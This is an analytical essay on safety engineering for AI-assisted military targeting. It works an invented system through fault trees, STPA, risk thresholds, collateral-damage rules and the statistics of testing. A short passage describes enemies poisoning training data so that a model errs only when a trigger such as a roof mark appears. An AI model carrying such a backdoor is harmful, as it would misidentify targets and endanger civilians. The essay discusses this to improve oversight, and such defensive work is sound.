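British contractors work from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Defence Standard 00-56. Its definition of "safe" covers death, injury and damage to the health of "people, including UK MOD employees and the general public". This could include foreign civilians, but the definition does not mention them. The ministry derives the safety duty from British law on employers, which does not usually protect people such as a family living beside an enemy warehouse, and which does not apply overseas. The ministry's policy is to achieve equally good outcomes abroad as far as is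 reasonably practicable.

Even if the engineer lists enemy civilians in a target area among the people at risk, nobody represents them when the Pentagon accepts a risk. MIL-STD-882E requires a "user representative" to agree before an official accepts a High or Serious risk, but when a system enters service, this person represents its users. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the danger.

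In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) use a broader definition of safety from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: "freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes". They ask who decides what is undesirable, a question an analyst has to answer before using Leveson's method to find hazards.

### Fault trees and failure modes

A fault tree, one of two older and more common methods, works backwards from an unwanted event through its possible causes. The engineer joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if they must occur together. In the invented system, a mistaken strike requires a wrong nomination and an approver who accepts it. If 5% of nominations are wrong and approvers miss 20% of those, the AND gate gives 1%, or ten mistaken strikes per 1,000 nominations.

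Suppose the army adds a second approver who also misses 20% of errors. If the two approvers' misses were independent, only two mistaken strikes a day would remain. But if both approvers look at the same outdated map, the second may well accept the same ten buildings that the first wrongly accepted. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fault tree accounts for it correctly only if the engineer already knows about the shared map and includes it.

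Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from a system's components. For each one, the engineer asks how it could fail and what would happen next. A database server might crash, corrupt a record or reply too slowly. The analysis won't include a record that is intact but six years out of date unless the engineer thinks to add it, because the server hasn't failed.

Both methods can include an outdated record, and a good analyst would probably add one. MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard, helps because it requires engineers to examine how people interact with the system, its intended use and its environment. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it covers the map. The standard also describes an analysis for several systems working together, but a contractor has to do it only if the contract requires it. None of this gives engineers a systematic way to look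 for bad decisions by people whose equipment is working.

### STPA on the invented system

Leveson designed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe decisions as well as broken parts. She treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when whoever or whatever controls a process lets it enter a dangerous state. The analyst states the losses and hazards, draws the control loops, lists the unsafe control actions, and looks for why each might occur.

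For the invented system, the engineer might choose three losses:

- civilians die, or civilian property is lost, in a mistaken strike;
- civilians near a lawful target suffer excessive harm;
- the army's own troops die because nobody attacked a real threat.

The last one belongs on the list because a system that never nominated any targets would avoid the other two. The corresponding hazards are conditions that exist before anyone gets hurt. For example, a building with no current military use is on the approved target list, the approver underestimates how many people are near a lawful target, or a launcher that threatens troops is missing from the target list.

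The count of 50 wrong nominations leaves out bystanders killed in strikes on lawful targets, who could outnumber the people killed in mistaken strikes. Suppose each of the ten mistaken strikes that get past the approvers kills eight civilians, all 950 military buildings are hit, and one in five of those hits kills a person next door. The daily toll would be 80 deaths in mistaken strikes and 190 beside lawful targets. In this example, whose figures are also invented, an army that halved its mistaken strikes would still cause 230 of the 270 daily civilian deaths.

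Some or all of the 190 deaths might be lawful under the rule of proportionality. An engineer can't make that judgement for the approver but can list conditions that would make it unsound, such as basing it on an estimate of how many people are nearby at 3 a.m. when the strike will take place at noon.

In the control loop, the approver can approve, postpone, reject or cancel a strike. The approver receives information from the nomination, which includes coordinates, a rank and a summary, and later from damage reports. From this, the approver forms what Leveson calls a process model, a picture of what the building is used for and who is inside. In a second loop above this one, the commander decides how many approvers are on duty and how many strikes to carry out, and receives a daily count of targets hit. If the count doesn't include mistakes, the commander has little reason to slow the pace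 of strikes.

STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the approver.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting when the action creates a hazard | Approving a strike on a former barracks that is now a school |
| Not acting when action is needed | Failing to cancel a strike on a warehouse after a drone shows a crowd gathering outside |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | Approving a strike before the estimate of people nearby arrives |
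| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Leaving an approval in force for a week after the launchers have left |

Only the school example requires an incorrect nomination. In the others, the system could have identified the building correctly when it made the recommendation.

The engineer then asks why a competent approver would do these things. For the school, the database may hold an entry that was correct years ago but is now out of date. US intelligence maps were reportedly out of date in this way for the school in Minab. The software retrieves the entry and the summary repeats it, so the approver is wrong about the building even though all the information on the screen is consistent. The engineer could require the software to show when someone last confirmed the building's use, and to block the nomination if that was too long ago.

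Civilian use may also be missing from the records. If bombing destroys a street and twelve families move into an empty warehouse overnight, the warehouse won't be on a no-strike list of registered hospitals and schools. The software finds no civilian entry and displays "no known civilian presence". This is accurate, but a busy approver can easily take it to mean that the warehouse is empty. The system should distinguish between "someone checked and found no civilians" and "nobody has checked".

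Sources can also copy one another. One agency reports from the old map that the building is a barracks, an allied agency repeats the report, and an analyst's note cites the ally. The fusion software now has three reports that agree. Suppose the building had a 20% chance of being military before any report came in, and each report is four times as likely if the building is military as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 50%, and three independent reports would raise it to about 94%. The army has only one piece of evidence, so 50% is correct, but software that counts the reports separately will show 94%. To prevent this, the software has to record where each report got its information.

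*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, groups the possible safeguards into inherently safe designs, safety reserves, ways to fail safely and procedures. In the invented system, an inherently safe design might never nominate a building that any record had listed as a school, even though it would then miss some real barracks. A safety reserve might require two reports with separate origins where one would usually be enough. The system would fail safely if it withheld nominations whenever a data feed stopped, instead of using the last data it received.

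A rule that approvers must read the estimate of people nearby is a procedure. The Department of Defense does not let a programme record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of procedures, doctrine, training or warnings, however good they are.

STPA has limits. It produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether old entries cause 30 of the 50 daily errors or three. It also depends on what the analyst is allowed to see, so an engineer without clearance to trace intelligence reports cannot discover that one was copied from another. And it covers only the losses on its list. If an army left out foreign civilians, the analysis would thoroughly cover how to protect the army's own troops but not those civilians.

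### How errors pass from one component to the next

Assaad and Williams describe three kinds of complexity that make hazards harder to predict. They write about the decision to go to war, which is much rarer than the approval of a strike. They imagine a system in which some AI models monitor sensors for signs of attack, others search intelligence and news reports for unusual items, and a third group uses the resulting threat analysis to suggest strategies. As far as they know, no state uses AI this way yet, except indirectly through intelligence work. They therefore argue from reasoning and historical cases such as the Cuban missile crisis, not from tests of a working system.

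Interactive complexity comes from the connections between components. An error in one can cause errors in others, and a small cause can have a large effect, which makes the original fault hard to find. In one example, developers train a model of an enemy's movements on peacetime data, and leaders rely on it in a crisis. Similarly, a targeting model that had learned a city's normal traffic might flag a night convoy of fleeing families as suspicious, and every later component would use that flag as input.

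Small errors in each component could add up to roughly the invented system's 50 wrong nominations in 1,000. Suppose each nomination passes through an image detector, fusion software, a ranking model and a language model that writes the summary. If each component independently introduced an error in 1.3% of cases, and no later component corrected it, about 5% of nominations would be wrong.

Errors can also become more convincing as they pass from one component to the next. Suppose the detector marks a shape beside a warehouse as a launcher with 60% confidence. The fusion software keeps the label, drops the confidence score, and links the site to a phone that someone once used near a real launcher. The ranking model puts the building near the top because launchers are valuable targets. The language model then writes "active launcher site". Each component may have met its specification, but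 the approver sees a firm statement based on a detection that was only 60% confident.

The error can persist after the strike. If the damage-assessment software receives the same label, it may classify a burnt truck as a destroyed launcher. If developers then add that image to the training data, the next version will be more confident about similar buildings. Assaad and Williams's imagined system has no such feedback loop, so the problem may be worse in targeting than in the case they discuss.

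Software complexity, as Assaad and Williams use the term, comes from models that learn from data and give probabilistic outputs that people find hard to explain. An approver who sees a surprising nomination may be unable to tell whether the system has found something new or made a mistake. Assaad and Williams add that a machine's unpredictability stays within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. The invented system can only recommend buildings, but that limit prevents none of its 50 daily errors, which are all buildings.

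Dynamic complexity concerns speed and scale, including how fast AI changes and how old its data is. Reports reach a system after different delays, so a recommendation may combine information from different times. Suppose a photograph from Monday shows launchers at a warehouse, and intercepted calls from Thursday show that people are inside. The launchers left on Tuesday, and families moved in on Wednesday. A system that combines the two reports will describe an occupied launcher site, although the launchers and the families were never there at the same time.

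Assaad and Williams stress that nobody can realistically test a system that supports decisions to go to war until leaders face such a decision. This part of their argument is weaker for targeting, because an army that strikes hundreds of buildings can check many of its past nominations, if it is willing to. Their recommendation of a formal safety review applies well to targeting. Trained experts would conduct the review, could decide against using the system at all, and would name the events that require a new review. For the invented system, those events could include a new data source or a move to another city.

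### When the enemy causes the errors

Random failures don't adapt, so engineers can measure how often a camera works badly in fog and expect similar results tomorrow. But an enemy can study which buildings the army strikes and then change what the army's sensors detect. Decoys are an old example, and the law of war permits them.

Deception also invalidates fault-tree calculations that assume errors are independent. Suppose an image detector and a heat sensor each mistake an ordinary truck for a launcher 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.25% of trucks. But an enemy who puts a heater inside a launcher-shaped decoy may fool both almost every time.

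The enemy may want to make the army waste bombs or to disguise real launchers as delivery vans. It could also try to provoke a strike on civilians so that it can blame the army. Occupied shelters would then replace some of the empty sheds on the list. Errors might stay at 50 a day while their consequences became much worse, and an engineer who watched only the error rate would not notice.

An enemy can also interfere before the system enters service. Johnson and colleagues cite research on adversaries who plant false information in training data so that a model learns something false. For instance, if developers collect photographs from the internet, an enemy might post mislabeled pictures. The corrupted model can perform normally in tests and make errors only when a particular pattern appears, such as a mark painted on a roof. To fix it, the developers would need to know where their training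 images came from.

An enemy could also exploit time pressure. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people should weigh the options when time allows, and that decisions may need more automation when it doesn't. They studied air and missile defence, where a missile may be seconds from a ship. A strike on a warehouse is rarely so urgent. If an army applied the same rule to buildings, an enemy could weaken human review by setting out a hundred decoys on the same night.

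In STPA, the engineer can list enemy deception as another reason the approver's information may be false. Estimating how often it will happen is much harder, because the enemy can change its methods after every strike. One way to look for these causes is to have people play the enemy. DeLuca and Vega described such "red teams" in 2024, along with civilian environment teams, whose members know how people live in an area and help correct bias in identifying targets. A red team could build decoys and try to get a school onto the target list. The army could also check a random sample of each day's nominations against a source the enemy doesn't know about, since a decoy that looks real on every camera may not fool an informant on the street.

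## Setting a tolerable rate of mistaken strikes

Besides a list of hazards, the army needs a risk threshold so that engineers know how much risk to allow. If a system's risk is above the threshold, the army may not use it without further measures. The approvers in the working example let through ten mistaken strikes a day. Someone has to decide whether that is too many and, if so, what number would be low enough.

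### How other industries decide what is safe enough

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, helped turn this question into a field of study. In a 1969 paper in Science, he compared the death rates of activities that people already accepted. He estimated that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to one a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and having designers aim for a far lower rate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites this limit in arguing that military AI needs its own thresholds.

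An army that bombs a city will exceed Starr's limit quickly. If each mistaken strike kills eight people, ten such strikes a day in a city of a million would reach the yearly limit in 30 hours, and even one every ten days would reach it in about four months. Starr was writing about people who live near a power station and get electricity from it. Civilians under air attack have not chosen the risk and often gain nothing from it, so his reasoning would suggest a stricter limit for them.

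Engineers distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose two armies each carry out 1,000 strikes a day. One mistakenly destroys ten sheds a day, killing a watchman in each. The other mistakenly hits one school every 17 days, killing 170 people. Both kill an average of ten people a day by mistake, but the second makes only one mistake in 17,000 strikes, so it would more easily meet a limit based on error rate alone. To account for this, engineers could add a stricter limit for buildings that may hold many civilians.

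Starr himself used the terms for two ways of valuing harm. A society can add up all the harm, or it can give extra weight to harm concentrated on one person, so that a year of disability for one person counts as worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. Khlaaf and Myers West report his view that autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the first, "societal" way, while democracies mix the two. The choice matters in targeting if most mistaken strikes hit the same few streets.

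Under IEC 61508, a safeguard's integrity level depends on how much risk the company can tolerate. Suppose a chemical tank would burst from pressure once a year without a shut-off valve, and the company can tolerate one burst in 500 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to level 2.

British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The British regulator's guidance treats a risk to the public above one death a year per 10,000 people as intolerable in most cases. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate.

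### Thresholds for the invented system

This example assumes that aircraft strike every nomination the invented army's approvers accept, about 1,000 a day. If one accepted nomination in 1,000 is wrong, the army makes about one mistaken strike a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, it makes about one every ten days. The army's present rate is about one in 100.

The table treats the approvers as a safeguard, like the valve, because they are needed each time the software makes a wrong nomination. It uses the failure probabilities that Khlaaf and Myers West give for the four integrity levels.

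| Integrity level | Share of wrong nominations the safeguard misses | Mistaken strikes if 50 nominations a day are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (the invented approvers) | 20% | 10 a day |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | from one every 2 days to 5 a day |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | from one every 20 days to one every 2 days |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | from one every 200 days to one every 20 days |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | from one every 2,000 days to one every 200 days |

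The approvers in the invented example don't reach even the lowest level. To get down to one mistaken strike a day, they would have to catch 49 of the 50 daily errors, which is level 1. To get down to one every ten days, they could miss only one error in 500, which is level 2. The army could also get down to one mistaken strike a day by improving the software so that it made five wrong nominations a day instead of 50, if the approvers still caught 80% of them.

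The table applies lenient limits to the approvers, because its failure probabilities from IEC 61508 are for safeguards that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For a safeguard in constant use, the standard limits failures per hour, and even level 1 allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An army that strikes hundreds of buildings a day is unlikely to meet that limit, so copying the industrial figures would amount to a ban.

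A maximum error rate per strike also doesn't limit the number of strikes. If an army doubles its strikes and keeps its error rate at one in 1,000, it kills twice as many people by mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a count of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven. At an error rate of one in 1,000, 13 or 14 of those strikes would have been mistaken, and at one in 10,000, one or two. A threshold for a whole campaign could limit the total number of mistaken strikes as well as the rate.

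The commentary's main criticism is that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A limit on mistaken strikes needs consequences like these, because a commander who exceeds it early in a war will have strong reasons to continue. The limit is also useful only if tests can show that a system meets it, and a lower limit requires more tests.

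### The numbers that armies already use

US forces have detailed numerical rules for collateral damage, which is harm to civilians and civilian property near a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At the first three, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, sized so that an unprotected person standing outside it should have less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. If the area contains no civilian building or other protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops.

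Suppose a block of flats stands 50 metres from the suspected warehouse, inside the hazard area. The analyst can propose a different weapon or, at the fourth level, a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode inside the warehouse. At this level, the blast must cause less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings. If the hazard area shrinks to 40 metres, the estimate is low again. If the flats are still inside it, the analyst moves to the fifth level and uses population tables to estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure.

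The planners then compared this estimate with a casualty cut-off value in the rules for the operation. If the estimate was higher, the decision went to a more senior level. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that a target with a value of zero was one that forces could hit with no chance of killing civilians. The cut-off did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

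The Pentagon has since dropped the cut-off value. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that with such a number, commanders have to discuss what harm is acceptable before they enter a theatre of war. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated. But Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties, told the publication that predicted and actual harm differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics on how well the method works. A cut-off of ten deaths means little if strikes expected to kill ten people often kill 30. Defense Daily notes that correcting the method could also help commanders, because the method may overestimate harm in some cases and prevent strikes without good reason.

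All these figures assume that the target is what the army thinks it is. The first of the method's five questions is whether anyone has positively identified the target, but the damage analyst only confirms that somebody has done this, and stops if nobody has. The rest of the analysis covers who and what is nearby. If staff have mistaken a school for a barracks, the analyst can correctly calculate a low risk to the houses next door without counting the children inside the school.

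This is a large gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, though they give no figures and are counting incidents, not deaths. The US military has numerical limits for harm around a correctly identified target, but its public documents contain no comparable limit for misidentification. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passers-by.

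The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required images used for an estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed. This limit bears indirectly on identification. An analyst looking at images that recent might have noticed a playground and realized that a barracks had become a school years earlier, but the limit would not have helped the analyst detect families who had moved into a warehouse the previous week.

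The United States has also used a threshold expressed in words. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that no civilians would be hurt in drone strikes outside active war zones. PBS reports that strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became much rarer afterwards. This suggests that a strict standard can limit the number of strikes as well as their errors, though it doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall. The administration did not apply the standard to the air war in Iraq and Syria.

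None of these figures is quite as binding as a ceiling in a civil industry. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its estimation method as a decision aid "rather than a restrictive framework", and the Joint Chiefs say their method should not be the sole reason to delay firing on a lawful target.

Newer US rules may differ, but outsiders can't check. The successor to the 2015 method is classified, and the last public version of the Pentagon's general targeting doctrine dates from 2018. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision has new material on reducing civilian harm and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

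### Why the law of war has no fixed rate

Like ALARP, the duty to take feasible precautions requires people to do what is practicable, so it demands more as precautions become easier. If an analyst can check a building against yesterday's drone footage in two minutes, an army would struggle under either rule to defend skipping the check.

The two duties involve different considerations, however. Under ALARP, a company that leaves out a precaution must show that its burden would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A commander deciding what is feasible may consider the success of the mission and the danger to troops, and the law doesn't favour safety in the same way. Oversight also differs, because a regulator can inspect a factory and shut it down, while a commander is usually overseen only by superiors and military lawyers. If a court ever reviews the strike, it will ask what was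 reasonable given what the commander knew at the time.

An approver who has to get through 1,000 nominations in a shift cannot study each one for ten minutes, so the commander can argue that a longer check wasn't feasible that day. A safety regulator would look at earlier decisions and ask why the army bought software that makes 1,000 nominations a day and assigned one person to check them. The law of war also applies to some extent before a strike. Assaad and Dorsey stress that armies must take constant care to spare civilians throughout hostilities, and this duty could cover staffing. But lawyers have far more practice judging attacks than staffing plans.

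Proportionality is even harder to express as a rate, because commanders must judge it one attack at a time. Killing three bystanders to destroy an empty truck may be excessive, while killing ten to stop a missile about to hit a crowded station may not be. A monthly average would hide an excessive strike among hundreds that harmed nobody. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for this judgement into software.

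A tolerable rate of mistaken strikes applies only to errors that nobody has spotted. An approver who knows that a building is a school can't approve a strike on it on the grounds that the army is still under its limit for the month.

Judging each strike separately can miss how errors add up. Suppose each approved building is 99% likely to be military. An approver could defend any one of these decisions as reasonable, but an army that strikes 1,000 such buildings in a day should expect ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 buildings are military is about four in 100,000. Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, argues for a legal duty to identify targets positively, but states that accepted this duty would still have to decide how certain an identification must be. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, finds no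 explicit legal limit on where an army may use AI between finding a target and striking it. An army or a legislature would have to adopt any threshold for the whole system as an extra rule, and each strike would still have to be lawful.

### Whether beating human analysts is enough

Some people think the threshold should be human performance. Analysts also mistake schools for barracks, and the Joint Chiefs' footnote about misidentification dates from 2015, before Maven existed. If analysts are wrong about 8% of buildings and software about 5%, rejecting the software means 30 more wrong nominations in every 1,000. One could even argue that the duty to take feasible precautions requires an army to use the better tool. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a US defence official made a similar claim, calling Maven a "better layer of protection"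 for civilians, but outsiders can't test this without published error rates.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the baseline for safety. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system does while trying to carry out its task, not whether it does the task as well as a person. This is convincing for a reactor, which can generate electricity well and still leak radiation, but less so for targeting, where nominating a school for a strike is both a failure at the task and the source of the harm.

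Khlaaf and Myers West's stronger argument is that AI fails differently from people, and less predictably. Ten tired analysts will probably make ten unrelated mistakes, whereas one model might nominate every school in a city with a certain kind of roof as a target on the same morning. Even if the average error rates were the same, the model's errors would do more harm before anyone noticed the pattern. They add that researchers on self-driving cars have criticised comparisons with human drivers as flawed and misleading.

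The number of nominations creates another difficulty. If the analysts with the 8% error rate made 100 nominations a day, eight would be wrong. The software has a 5% error rate but makes 1,000 nominations a day, so 50 are wrong. Each of its nominations is less likely to be wrong than an analyst's, but it still sends the approvers about six times as many civilian buildings.

The result also depends on which humans the army compares the software with. An analyst with a week to study one warehouse will do better than one with five minutes, and an army that cuts its staff makes the software look better. The New Republic, citing The Intercept, reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine. The center's staff did not select targets, but their work was meant to help the people who select them avoid harming civilians.

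There is still a good case for the human baseline. Khlaaf and Myers West note that older writing on risk, including Starr's, made no comparison with human error because human labour could not replace the systems it studied, such as reactors. Human analysts can replace targeting software, so an army that rejects the software will use analysts instead, and they will also make mistakes. Comparing a new system with the old one is also established practice in some industries. French railway engineers, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

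The word "overall" in the French rule could resolve part of the dispute, because an army would compare the total harm from the old and new ways of targeting, including the effect of striking more buildings. The hypothetical system would probably fail that comparison despite its lower error rate. But the rule sets no ceiling on harm, so if the old way was terrible, a system that was only slightly better would pass. An army could require a system both to pass a comparison with its analysts and to stay within an absolute limit.

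### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West want an absolute limit to be set through democratic deliberation. They cite Starr's view that a technical expert in a democracy should measure risks and let society's decision-makers judge which are acceptable. They think AI companies have taken over that judgment, partly by redefining terms such as "safety case". They propose bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary. The AI Now Institute, where both work, warns in a post that without enforceable thresholds people end up accepting arbitrary ones by default. In the working example, an army that fields the system without discussing a limit has in effect accepted ten mistaken strikes a day.

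The most serious objection is that the people at risk have no vote. Residents near a planned reactor can lobby their representatives or vote them out, but a family living beside a warehouse in an enemy city can't. The voters who can may gladly accept more risk to that family in return for less risk to their own soldiers, so even a democratic process could produce a very lax threshold.

Khlaaf and Myers West don't resolve this, though they list "to whom safety is afforded" among the questions that deliberation would have to answer. Their best defence is that the alternatives are worse. Foreign civilians have no vote in a software company or a classified Pentagon meeting either, but a legislature has to debate at least partly in public, where aid groups, courts and other governments can object. The law of war would also still set a minimum that no vote could lower.

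Another objection is that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, as Khlaaf and Myers West accept, and armies are already using the systems. The AI Now Institute argues that the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is sufficient assurance. A moratorium would prevent the software's errors, but people would still choose targets, and their error rates are no better known.

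Before setting a tolerable rate, legislators could question defence officials. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) discusses what members should ask them about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A committee could ask what share of target nominations officials expect to be wrong, and at what share they would stop using the system. It could also ask what rate they would accept if the people in the buildings were American troops. The law doesn't require the two rates to be equal, but officials would have to explain any difference.

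## Testing whether the system meets the threshold

Suppose the invented army sets its threshold at one mistaken strike per 1,000 nominations its approvers accept. Before using the system, it needs evidence that the true rate is lower. Testers could take nominations that approvers accepted in trials, find out what each building really was, and count the mistakes. A short calculation gives the number of cases they need, but its assumptions are much harder to meet when testing a targeting system for a city at war than when testing a pressure valve.

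### How many cases a test needs

If a system's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. A system exactly at a threshold of one error in 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the error rate is below the threshold.

Testers usually ask for 95% confidence, which means running enough cases, n, that a system with an error rate exactly at the threshold, p, would complete them all without an error only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. If testers find errors, they need more cases to reach the same confidence.

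| Threshold | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Most of the effort goes into finding the right answers. If an investigator needs half a day to establish what a building is used for, 3,000 buildings would take one person more than six years, and 30,000 would take about 65.

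A test that allows no errors also fails many systems that meet the threshold. A system with half the permitted error rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the threshold. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to the developer but costs more.

A small sample is enough to expose a bad system. The hypothetical software is wrong about 5% of its nominations, so a sample of 60 would contain about three errors. If approvers catch four errors in five, the software itself can be wrong about up to five nominations in 1,000 and still meet the threshold. Testing 600 nominations and finding no errors would be enough to show that it stays within this limit, but the army would also need separate evidence that approvers catch four errors in five.

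### What changes between the test and the war

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble those the system handles in use, the testers know the right answer to each test case, and nobody changes the system afterwards.

The data developers use to train or test a model are often a poor match for the data it receives in use. This difference is called distribution shift. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of a targeting system that performs well on land in a temperate climate and is then used at sea or near a desert, where dust clouds may be common. They add that if an enemy fields a new vehicle, an image model won't recognise it, even as something new.

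A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston might fail in Russia or Germany because the buildings there look different. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with overhead images of the three places side by side.

A model can perform badly in the tropics even if its training data included tropical images. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that this can happen when developers repeatedly test and adjust the model in one setting, such as temperate Europe, because it can come to fit that setting too closely.

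A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one type of building. Suppose testers show the system 1,000 civilian buildings, including 20 schools, and it wrongly nominates ten of the schools and nothing else. Its false-alarm rate is 1% overall but 50% for schools. Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring errors separately for each group of interest. They stress that subject experts have to choose the groups, because no statistical method can reliably find them in the data. Each group also needs enough test cases. Testers would need about 3,000 schools, more than most cities have, to show that the system would nominate fewer than one school in 1,000.

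Drone video makes it easy to collect test cases that aren't independent. Thirty frames of each of 100 warehouses make 3,000 images, but a system that is right about a warehouse in one frame will probably be right in the next. The test then has closer to 100 independent cases, which can show at best that the error rate is below about 3%. Cases from different buildings also aren't independent if the buildings' records come from the same outdated map.

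The system rarely stays the same for long, because developers retrain a model, a supplier replaces the language model, or staff connect a new data feed. Strictly, each change requires another 3,000 clean cases. Old cases no longer count as new if developers have used them to find and fix errors. Kroll and Berzins cite a study in which leading models did poorly on standard image tests that researchers had rebuilt with new pictures. Some models also keep learning in the field, which can help them adapt to a new city but can make them worse at recognising rare objects they have not encountered recently.

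An army at war is unlikely to repeat the full test every month. It could rerun the old cases to catch obvious damage and test a smaller number of new ones, but it would have to accept that the original 95% confidence no longer applied.

Software can detect some of these changes while the system is in use. Kroll and Berzins suggest stating a safety argument's assumptions clearly enough that the system can warn people when one no longer holds. If testers used only summer images taken from a steep angle, the system could flag a winter image or one taken from a shallower angle. It couldn't flag a warehouse that families had moved into overnight if the roof looked the same.

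### When almost every building is civilian

A targeting system scans far more civilian buildings than military ones, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong nominations. Suppose the invented system gets its 1,000 daily nominations by scanning 100,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are military. It correctly nominates 950 of the military buildings (95%) and wrongly nominates about 50 of the 99,000 civilian ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.05%), so about 5% of its nominations are wrong.

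The army then moves to a city with different roofs, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%. The system still finds 950 military buildings, but it now nominates 990 civilian ones, so 51% of its 1,940 nominations are wrong.

The system's accuracy, meaning the share of all buildings it classifies correctly, falls only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.0%. Software that never nominated anything would also be 99.0% accurate, because 99 in every 100 buildings are civilian. Anyone told that a targeting system is 99% accurate therefore needs to ask what the percentage refers to.

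A larger share of nominations can be wrong even if the detector's error rates stay the same. In a city with only 100 military buildings among 100,000, the original system would find 95 of them and nominate about 50 civilian ones, so about a third of its nominations would be wrong. This share could also grow within one city as the army destroyed the real targets and kept scanning.

A test with equal numbers of military and civilian images would hide this problem. Given 1,000 of each, a system with the 1% false-alarm rate would make 950 correct nominations and ten wrong ones, so only about 1% of its nominations would be wrong, compared with 51% in the city.

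Testers can avoid this distortion by letting the system scan a whole, realistic city and checking the buildings it nominates. The hypothetical system would have to scan about 300,000 buildings to produce 3,000 nominations, but the testers would need to investigate only the 3,000. This test would not show how many military buildings the system had missed.

### Published results for targeting models

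The best-known test result comes from an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports how Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it. The program performed well at first, when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson estimated that it was right about 25% of the time.

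Simpson said the algorithm was 90% confident, a figure that came from the model's own scores and not from a test. Military Times, which dates his remarks to 2021, reports this correctly. The story is often retold as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who wrote about risk thresholds with Myers West, said the Air Force thought the model was 90% accurate.

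The difference matters to approvers because a high confidence score beside a nomination may be no more reliable than the nomination itself. Simpson blamed the training data. The result is a good reason to be wary of changes in sensor and angle, but it is little help in estimating how often any other system will be wrong, because Defense One gives neither the number of images in the test nor a false-alarm rate.

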